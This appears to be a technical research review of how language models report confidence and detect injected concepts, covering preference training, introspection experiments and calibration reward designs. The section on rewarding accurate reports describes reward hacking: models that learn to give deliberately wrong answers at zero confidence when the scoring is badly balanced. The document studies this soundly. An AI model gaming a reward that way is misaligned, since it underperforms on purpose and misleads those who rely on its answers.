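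So pretraining can build the estimate that the hedging account requires, but this argument doesn't show that pretraining teaches a model to put that estimate into words. If a training text reads "the treaty dates from 1847, I think", the loss on "I think" depends only on whether the writer hedged. A model that predicts these words perfectly will hedge as often as writers do, which may not match how often the model is wrong.

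Later training tends to damage the calibration of sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base Mistral model with two models trained from it. The one trained to imitate example responses was still fairly well calibrated, but the one trained further with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of responses with one preferred to the other, was significantly miscalibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) also links post-training to systematic overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar decline on multiple-choice questions, even when accuracy improves. It also cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Since the answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, some of that confidence seems to come from the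 assistant's role.

Early research on self-evaluation was encouraging, but some of it relied on extra training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers, and that several models could be trained to predict whether they knew an answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state probabilities such as "61%". Fine-tuning may have created the link between internal estimates and words, or it may have used one that the model had already learned in pretraining.

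In models without such training, *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a low correlation between stated confidence and confidence computed from token probabilities. For one model, the two measures rose together on one dataset but were almost unrelated on another.

### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can also test for acting by changing a model's activations without changing the text. Imitating people gives a model no obvious way to report such a change accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by injecting concepts. He took a model's activations on text with a distinctive feature, such as capital letters, and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected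 an injected "thought".

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. In Lindsey's main example, the model reported the injection before the concept had affected its output, so it can't have detected the injection from its own earlier output.

Another of his experiments is closer to ordinary self-report. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply, and the model then described it as an accident. When he also added a vector for bread to the activations before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The transcript was the same both times, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations. This is coupling in the sense used here, although the model was reporting an intention rather than a chance of success.

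### The stage of training at which detection appears

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* investigated where the ability comes from. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of trials with a real one, so it couldn't tell them apart. To find out when this changes, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The base model and the checkpoint trained to imitate example responses both failed. After the next stage, DPO, the model detected a moderate share of real injections and almost never raised a false alarm.

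The researchers then ran their own short training experiments, starting from the checkpoint before DPO. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Developers' checkpoint before DPO | −11.5 |
| Developers' checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| Short run of DPO | +14.4 |
| A different contrastive method | +14.3 |
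| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| Imitating the rejected responses | −16.2 |

Injections garble some responses, and the researchers counted those as failures to detect anything. This may explain the negative figures, which otherwise look as though the models detected injections and denied them. The positive effects are modest. After the short run of DPO, the model both detected the injection and named the concept in 7.0% of trials.

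The last OLMo checkpoint adds reinforcement learning, and the researchers plotted its detection rates. But they attribute the ability to DPO, and the short runs in the table don't include reinforcement learning. They therefore leave open whether outcome rewards would strengthen the ability, weaken it or produce it without DPO.

### Why contrast might matter

The researchers didn't identify why DPO works where imitation fails, but the form of its update suggests a reason. For a prompt *x* with preferred response *y*₊ and rejected response *y*₋, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

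$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi(y_+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_-\mid x)\right]$$

where β is a constant, *m* measures how far training has already shifted the model toward the preferred response, and σ(−*m*) makes the update smaller as that shift grows. Imitation uses only the first gradient, so it reinforces everything about the preferred response. In DPO, the effects of whatever the two responses share tend to cancel.

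If both responses are fluent and accept the user's premise, but the rejected one also makes an unsupported claim, DPO trains the model against that claim in particular. Over many pairs, a model might learn to deny things unless it has evidence for them, which would explain why false alarms fell. This is a guess, but it fits the finding that preference pairs from any single domain gave some ability to detect injections. Mathematics pairs alone gave a difference of +7.8.

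It also fits the circuit that the researchers found in Gemma. Some features in the later layers, called *gates*, promote the answer "No" by default. Many features in earlier layers respond to injections and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The main gate responded much more weakly in the base model.

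Pretraining may supply the evidence that overrides a model's default answer of "No". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a base OLMo model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. It was right 89.6% of the time when the change was in the first layer and 37.7% when it was in a later one, where chance was 11.1%. The question assumes that a change occurred, so the model doesn't need a default "No". Rubin and colleagues point out that their task differs from yes-or-no detection and doesn't directly test the DPO result.

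They also found that the model contained the information well before it could report it. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a probe could locate the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. The model learned to answer later in pretraining, without any reward for doing so.

GRPO is contrastive too. When a group has one right response and one wrong one, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update follows the difference between their gradients, as it does in DPO. If DPO's effect comes from this contrast, outcome rewards could have a similar effect whenever unsupported claims are more common in wrong responses than in right ones. A researcher could test this by applying GRPO to the OLMo checkpoint from before DPO.

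### Signals that fade before the output

Later training also seems to hide part of the ability. A single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing this direction from Gemma3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse.

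To check this, they trained five models on pairs in which the preferred response affirmed having internal states, or something that plays a similar role. Detection improved in at least four of the five. Training the models to prefer tentative wording such as "I think" and "perhaps" had no effect, so learning to sound uncertain evidently didn't give them better access to their own states, at least for this task.

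In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a signal in a model's late layers that nearly disappears before the output. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then asked about it in the next turn. They tracked the answer through the network with the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply. In the output, it was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without.

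Adding a document about how models could access their earlier states raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. The document's explanation may not have caused the increase, since the most accurate combination in the study was a vague question with meaningless filler text. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found similar fading in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in their middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials. A model that reports nothing may therefore still have the relevant information in its activations.

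### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that models detect that something is unusual but often can't identify what it is. At the best injection layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named the concept in only 13.9% of trials. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". Some of its detections may also reflect a general tendency to agree. At one setting, injections led Qwen to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

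In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept without any direct change to its activations. Four open models frequently labelled these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect anomalies of any kind and don't monitor their internal states. But an unusual prompt also produces unusual activations, so a model that reports an injection is right that its state is unusual and wrong only about the cause. Its report can be coupled to its state without meeting their stricter standard, which requires a separate representation of that state.

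They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well, so the models could have succeeded without accessing their internal states.

Naphade and colleagues claim that introspection can emerge from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. It learned to predict the words without being trained to do so. But they allowed it to output only the 50 possible words. If training had simply linked each question to a word, the model would produce that word both when answering the question and when predicting its answer. The result looks more like training generalizing to similar text than like the model accessing an internal state.

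### From an injected concept to an estimate

The injection experiments answer part of the acting objection. A model can't learn from human text whether a researcher has added a vector to its activations, yet its answers can depend on whether someone has. Some models' activations can therefore causally affect how they describe themselves. It doesn't follow that a model's estimate of its chance of success affects its self-descriptions in the same way.

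Unlike an injection, which is an abnormal disturbance, a hard question is an ordinary event. A detector that only registers that something is odd also couldn't distinguish a 40% chance of success from a 70% chance. Detection in Gemma varied by concept, from 100% for "garlic" to 0% for "skepticism". The direction that separated detected concepts from undetected ones pointed toward words like "facts" and "knowledge" and away from "confused" and "ambiguous". States that resemble doubt may therefore be among the harder states to detect, though injecting the concept of doubt isn't the same as making a model unsure.

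Miao and Ungar's steering experiments show that pretraining had already connected some internal state to words of confidence. But that state could be a poor estimate of the model's own chance of being right, or a good estimate of how sure a person would sound. Measuring activity along their confidence direction on questions that are hard for people but easy for the model, or the reverse, could help distinguish these possibilities.

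## Rewarding the report for being accurate

The most direct way to train a model's stated confidence is to make the reward depend on it. During training, developers ask the model for its confidence, check its answer, and give more reward when the confidence matches the result. They have to choose the formula carefully, because some natural measures of agreement train a model to exaggerate and others train it to get questions wrong on purpose.

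### Why squared error works

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of problem, and training penalises the squared error of its stated confidence, a measure called the Brier score. If the model states 90%, the error is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states 60%, the errors are 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.24. For any chance of being right *p* and any stated confidence *q*, the average is

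$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule. Absolute error isn't one, because it can reward the model for overstating its confidence. When *p* is 60%, the average absolute error is 0.48 for a report of 60%, 0.42 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%, so the model does best by claiming to be certain.

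Squared error adds the push missing from the earlier worked example, in which a model stated "90%" or "50%" with equal probability after a wrong answer. The expected push on the log-odds of "90%" is now 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.81) = −0.14. After a right answer, when "90%" had a probability of 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.25 − 0.01) = +0.05. If something in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones, the model learns to report the difference. If nothing does, both pushes act on the same rule, and together they favour "50%", which is closer to the 60% of answers that are right.

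### Adding the score to the correctness reward

A model rewarded only for low squared error can reach zero error by writing an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. An honest model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% has an average error of 0.24. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with squared error as the only reward on four question sets, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all of them.

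Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds the usual reward for being right:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A calibrated report now earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This rises with *p*, so the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its true probability of being right.

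The two terms need the right balance. When Tan and colleagues doubled the weight on squared error, the average reward became 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. A model then scores higher on any question it would probably get wrong by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which gives a reward of 0. They tested this on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. Accuracy was lower than with training on correctness alone, at 53% instead of 63% on easy questions, 23% instead of 43% on medium ones and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones. With RLCR's weights it was 63%, 42% and 20%, so the incentive to fail deliberately was gone.

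RLCR's reward is also an average, over many thresholds *t*, of the abstention rewards described earlier, which subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer so that the threshold for answering is *t*. Tan and colleagues prove that such an average is a sound reward for stated confidence. Stating a confidence *c* counts as answering at every threshold below *c* and abstaining at every threshold above it. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one earns −*c*², which is RLCR's formula expanded. Other weights keep the same optimum but change the penalties for missing it. In most of Tan and colleagues' runs, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models.

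Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the altered HotpotQA and, separately, on mathematics. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a number. "Elsewhere" in the table means the average over question sets from other domains.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
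| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The models trained on correctness alone had never practised stating a confidence, which could exaggerate their difference from the RLCR models. But giving the correctness-only HotpotQA model RLCR's prompt, including the written analysis, lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. After training on HotpotQA, the ability to rank answers carried over almost completely to other domains, but much of the calibration did not.

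### Separating the answer from the report

In tests by Ma and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, RLCR was slightly more accurate than correctness-only training on three easier mathematics benchmarks but less accurate on two years of AIME problems, by 32.8% to 40.0% and 24.1% to 28.3%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these gaps are uncertain, but RLCR's formula gives a reason to expect them. At a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 when the model states 90% and only 0.1 when it states 5%. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard problems, its occasional successes there earn little credit, and it learns less from them. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore much of that credit, but RLCR leaves it out.)

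DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), the method that Ma and colleagues propose, avoids this by giving the answer and the confidence separate rewards:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = a, \qquad R_{\text{confidence}} = -\left|\,q - \left[\lambda\,\bar a + (1-\lambda)\,a\right]\right|$$

Here *ā* is the share of the group's rollouts that were right, and λ sets its weight. DCPO computes an advantage from each reward and applies it only to the matching tokens. The gradient conflict behind this design doesn't arise in overconfident models, as an earlier section showed, but separating the advantages still keeps errors in the report from distorting the credit for the answer. When the researchers removed this separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

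The group's average is a less noisy target than a single outcome, but it is the same for every attempt at a question, so training on it can't teach a model to tell good attempts from bad ones. Training on the group average alone gave an ECE of 0.209, while training on single outcomes alone gave 0.138 but lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

With both, DCPO was about as accurate as correctness-only training (60.4% when the model didn't have to state a confidence) and more accurate than RLCR (56.5%). Its ECE was only slightly better than RLCR's 0.139, but DCPO ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.914 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 0.823 for RLCR. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.175, compared with 48.2% and 0.186 for RLCR.

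DCPO has a flaw, however, because its reward uses absolute error. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward isn't a proper scoring rule, whereas Ma and colleagues' proof for the method assumes one. Suppose a model gets 60% of its attempts at a question right, can't tell which ones, and trains with λ = 0.5. The target is 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Stating 60% gives an average error of 0.24, but stating 80% gives only 0.20. If the model gets 40% right, its best report is 20%, so the reward favours exaggeration in both directions.

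When Fan and colleagues trained the same model with DCPO, its ECE in mathematics was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.199 they got by rewarding correctness alone. In code, its ECE and its average squared error were both 0.153. The two are always equal when every stated confidence is 0% or 100%, so the match is consistent with confidences drifting toward those extremes. By contrast, in Ma and colleagues' earlier runs, DCPO's confidences were more evenly spread than RLCR's.

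### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

RLCR and DCPO both train a number that the model samples as text, so an update can compare only the numbers that the model happens to write. Suppose the model writes "90%" or "50%" with equal probability after a flawed solution, and 30% would be the best report. Training makes "50%" more likely than "90%", but it can't reward a lower number until the model writes one by chance. Sampling also adds the variance of the reports, 0.04 in this case, to the average squared error. A model can avoid this added error by always writing the same number after a given text. Fan and colleagues found that sampled reports clustered on a few values, and that right and wrong answers often shared the same value.

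Their method, CREDO, replaces the sampled number with a *differentiable* report, meaning one that changes smoothly with the network's parameters. The researchers reserve two tokens, H and L, and compare their probabilities at a fixed position after the answer and a written analysis:

$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)} = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$$

The *z* values are the scores that the network converts into token probabilities. Because nothing is sampled at this step, training can follow the slope of the squared error directly. For a target *t*, that slope is

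$$\nabla (c-t)^2 = 2(c-t)\,c(1-c)\,\nabla(z_H - z_L)$$

If the readout is 0.7 and the target is 0.3, the factor in front is 2 × 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.168, so the update lowers the readout by an amount that depends on the size of the error. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes a similar choice for models that pick from listed options. When the right option is known, direct scoring reaches the same optimum as a sampled reward, without the sampling noise. CREDO still trains the answer by policy gradient because the grading program is not differentiable.

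Like DCPO, CREDO mixes the group's average into its target, but it uses squared error, which makes the effect predictable. With equal weights and groups of eight, the best readout gives 56% of the weight to the attempt's own chance of being right and 44% to the model's average on that question. If an attempt has a 90% chance of being right on a question the model gets right 60% of the time, the best readout is about 77%. The researchers accept this bias to get a steadier target.

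The table shows results in mathematics for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the mathematics ECE of models trained on code. CREDO's first three figures come from one training run, and the others are averages over three.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE after training on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.706 | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.682 | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.170 |
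| DCPO | 0.722 | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 0.753 | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.117 |

CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs most from the readout, which accounts for part of the gain in accuracy. Without this weighting, accuracy was 0.721. The readout is also useful for choosing which answers to trust. Among the half of code answers with the highest confidence, 88.5% were right with CREDO and 80.9% with RLCR.

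CREDO's number isn't quite a report in the sense used here, since the model never writes it. The difference *z_H* − *z_L* depends linearly on the last layer's activations, so the readout works much like a linear probe, except that training also changes the activations it reads. The number suits a program that routes questions, but a user who asks the model how sure it is will get an ordinary sentence, which CREDO trains only indirectly.

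### A number at the end or a warning in the middle

A confidence score given after the answer comes too late to prevent a mistake. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared this with letting the model write `<uncertain>` at any point in its reasoning. They trained both versions with GRPO on factual questions.

The confidence version used RLCR's reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's stated confidence had an average squared error of 0.166, compared with 0.23 for a model that always states 36%, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

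In the marker version, a right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't change the answer, and *p* is the probability that the answer is right, writing the marker earns 3.5*p* points on average and leaving it out earns 7*p* − 2. Writing the marker therefore scores higher on average when *p* is below about 57%. This makes the marker a one-bit report, much like abstaining, except that the model still has to answer.

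After training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of responses with wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, mostly because the model learned to finish its responses. The share that ended with a properly marked answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%, while accuracy among those responses barely changed, from about 30% to 29%.

The researchers also used each signal to decide when the model should search for evidence and answer again. With the end-of-answer confidence, the model searched on 48.1% of questions and scored 41.6% exact matches. With the marker, it searched on 61.4% and scored 40.9%. An untrained model scored 25.9% without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. The end-of-answer confidence was therefore slightly better for deciding whether to recheck a finished answer, and it required fewer searches. The marker has the advantage of showing where the reasoning became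 doubtful, though in the researchers' design a probe on nearby activations determines whether the model searches.

### How normalisation can spoil the target

A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that GRPO distorts the rule in this way when it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. They trained models to predict chance events, and every rollout in a group gave a probability for the same event and was scored against the same outcome.

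Suppose the event has a 60% chance, half the group states 60% and the other half states 90%. Under squared error, "90%" scores 0.15 better than "60%" if the event happens and 0.45 worse if it doesn't, so "60%" scores better on average, as it should. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between these gaps, as it did with the penalty for wrong answers. In either case, the better-scoring answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Since "90%" scores better 60% of the time, its average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and training reinforces it.

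Bereket and Leskovec used a logarithmic score. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed predictions to the highest or lowest number available, with an ECE of 0.239. GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO (which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group) all had an ECE of 0.005 or less. Clipping made almost no difference to calibration in the simulation, even with very tight limits. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect cells in a real experiment. ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and between 0.036 and 0.040 with the alternatives. They calculated that a squared-error reward would produce a similar bias, but they didn't train a model with one.

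Stated confidence in an answer is a slightly different case, because each rollout has its own answer. If a large group contains both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is roughly the same each time the question comes up, so dividing by it does little harm. The bias returns when all the rollouts share an outcome. If a model answers "York" in every attempt at the City of Culture question, the whole group is wrong, while on a similar question the whole group may be right. If the model can't tell such questions apart, the shared outcome is in effect a chance event. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues leave out the division. DCPO keeps it, and CREDO trains its readout without an advantage, which avoids the problem there.

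### An existing estimate or a new predictor

Squared error rewards the model for using any information that predicts success. The report could draw on the estimate that guides the model's actions, or it could come from a new predictor that relies on visible cues, such as the length of the solution. The altered HotpotQA contains one such cue, since anyone who reads the prompt can notice that a needed paragraph is missing.

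Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Words Fall Short* that activations contain much more information than rewarded reports convey. They compared RLCR's stated confidence with a separate estimator that predicts whether an answer is right. After training on HotpotQA, the estimator's AUROC was 0.161 higher than RLCR's in domain and 0.078 higher out of domain. They attribute RLCR's advantage in earlier comparisons to estimators that were trained for too long and overfitted.

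Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, made a similar comparison on mathematics and found that the estimator's advantage disappeared in other domains. The table shows the three studies' results, with AUROC for each method.

| Study and training | Estimator, in domain | RLCR, in domain | Estimator, elsewhere | RLCR, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
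| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Xu and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Xu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The estimator usually performs better in domain. Out of domain, it performs better only in the study that limited its training. That result fits the overfitting explanation but needs an independent test.

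Even if the estimator reliably outperformed the reports, that wouldn't show that the policy has an estimate it fails to report. The estimator is a second full-sized model that reads the prompt and the response, so it uses its own hidden states rather than the policy's. On RLCR's responses, it had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.596 for the stated confidence, so the text contained a good deal of evidence that another model could find but the report didn't use. A linear probe on the policy's own activations would be more relevant. Damani and colleagues trained one on the last layer of their correctness-only models, and it reached only 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.65 in mathematics, both below RLCR's reports. Probes on other layers might have done better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes of small models that hadn't been trained to report confidence. The probes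 had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was near chance, which the paper calls a failure of readout.

Some evidence suggests that rewards on the report mostly improve the expression of information the model already has. Fan and colleagues averaged out sampling noise and measured an AUROC in mathematics of 0.852 after RLCR and 0.858 after DCPO, no better than the 0.864 after training on correctness alone. The rewards had made the written numbers less noisy but hadn't improved the ranking behind them. Lowering ECE may require only rescaling the stated confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues did this to models that had no such training, keeping the order of the answers the same, ECE fell from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032.

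Guo and colleagues also found that training on end-of-answer confidence changed the probabilities of the confidence digits but left the geometry of the activations at that position almost unchanged. Training on the marker, however, altered the later layers considerably. They conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure from pretraining. That seems plausible, but the structure could just as easily represent visible cues as an estimate of success.

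An experiment that could decide the question would start with a model trained only on outcomes. Researchers would fit a probe that separates right from wrong attempts at the *same* question, so that it can't rely on the question's difficulty. They would then train the model with RLCR, refit the probe, and save a set of solutions. In the model before and after RLCR, they would keep the text of each solution unchanged, shift the activations along the probe's direction before the model states its confidence, and measure how far the stated confidence moves compared with random shifts of the same size. They would also have to remove any overlap between the probe's direction and the direction for stated confidence, because shifting along the latter would change the number whatever it was based on.

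The reverse test would change the cues, for example by padding a solution with harmless text, while holding the activity along the probe's direction at its original value. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows that interventions of this general kind are practical. It identifies a small circuit that inflates stated confidence, and intervening on that circuit improves calibration.

If shifting the internal estimate moves the report more after RLCR than before, the training has strengthened the link between the two. The training has instead produced a new predictor if the report gets better at predicting success but responds only to the padding.

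## Training the report to match an internal measurement

Scoring reports against outcomes requires an answer key. Developers can instead train the report to agree with something they measure in the model, such as a probe's reading of its activations or how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question again. These measurements can differ widely, especially when the model's answer is wrong.

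### Different targets for the same wrong answer

Recall that Qwen3-14B named York instead of Glasgow as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. Suppose it attempts the question ten times and says York nine times and Glasgow once. Any of these numbers could then serve as the target for its stated confidence in York:

| Target | Value | Needs the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the ten attempts | 90% | No |
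| Share of the ten attempts that were right | 10% | Yes |
| Outcome of this attempt | 0% | Yes |
| Probe's reading | 66% | Only to train the probe |

The ten attempts are invented, but the 66% is the reading that Xi and colleagues obtained.

If the target is agreement, the model should report 90%, because that accurately describes how settled it is on York. Researchers call this standard *faithful calibration*. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning by 1 − |*D* − *C*|, where *D* is how sure the wording sounds and *C* is an estimate of the model's internal confidence. The score doesn't depend on whether the step is correct.

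A model can't learn a separate number for every possible question. If training penalises squared error, the model learns the average target over the cases it can't tell apart. Suppose it is right on 60% of the questions for which it gives the same answer nine times in ten. Training it to report how often its answers agree would teach it to state 90% on all of them, while training it on whether its answers are correct would teach it to state 60%. A programmer deciding whether to run the tests again needs the 60%, though the 90% is more useful to a researcher studying the model's state.

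A probe trained to predict correctness leads to the same reports as outcomes do, if it is a good one. Let *a* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *h* be the activations. A perfect probe reads E[*a* | *h*], the chance of being right given those activations. If the report uses some information *I* that *h* also contains, the best report under squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[a \mid h]\,\big|\,I\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[a \mid I]$$

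which is also the best report when the target is the outcome. The probe's advantage is that it removes noise. This matters most in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate the target as text. If "100" follows 60% of similar answers and "0" follows the rest, the model learns to write "100" 60% of the time. With a probe's reading as the target, it sees "60" every time.

### Targets from a probe

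Xi and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each trivia question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's reading. In the York response, they changed 85 to 66, both at the end and where the model mentioned its confidence while reasoning. A second model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a 35. The researchers then fine-tuned the base checkpoint of the same model family on the edited responses.

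ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on new questions from the same set, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on average across three other sets. Fine-tuning without the replaced numbers left the model nearly as miscalibrated as before. Using the share of correct attempts as the target also gave worse calibration than using the probe's output, even though that share is a better estimate of accuracy. Xi and colleagues attribute this to variation in the share that the activations don't reflect, which the model can only memorise.

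Because the probe scored saved responses, training couldn't change the activations it read. This avoids the collapse that Yeung and Ramaswamy saw when they put a probe's score in the reward. However, the targets for Qwen3-14B were almost the same as the average reading for each question (correlation 0.987). Using that average instead lowered ECE on the other sets further, to 0.099. The model may therefore have learned to recognise from the text which questions it tends to know, instead of reading an internal estimate. The targets also came from the reasoning model's activations, but training started from the base version.

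Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) trains each model on readings of its own activations. Before training, eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters had an average stated confidence of about 95% to 99%, although probes on seven of them had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. A figure above 100% suggests that the model used information the probe missed and didn't just copy the probe's reading. At 70 billion parameters, training closed only 66% of the gap, as measured by a confidence computed from the probabilities of the number tokens.

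(The steering method of Miao and Ungar needs no such training, but someone has to run the probe each time the model answers.)

### Targets from repeated attempts

Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* set its method and success criterion before collecting any results. Gemma 3 4B attempted each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence was 5% if no attempt was right and rose to 95% if all ten were. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the target measures accuracy against an answer key rather than agreement among the attempts. The planned method kept only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right. After fine-tuning, AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509, which under the plan meant the project should stop.

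The filter had caused the failure by removing 893 questions, mostly ones the model never got right. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could fit them by always saying 95%. In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the same targets among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model trained on the unshuffled targets had learned something about which targets belonged to which questions.

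The rescued model was still poorly calibrated. It almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Imitation should produce this pattern, because on 84.6% of the training questions the model's ten attempts were all right or all wrong. The tests also used the most likely token at each step, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right would tend to get "95%". Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 7.6 with the filter, so learning from wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop.

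*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) also uses the share of correct attempts as its target, but trains only the tokens that state the confidence. It reports that this can produce well-calibrated confidence after written reasoning, and that the trained model adjusts the length of its responses.

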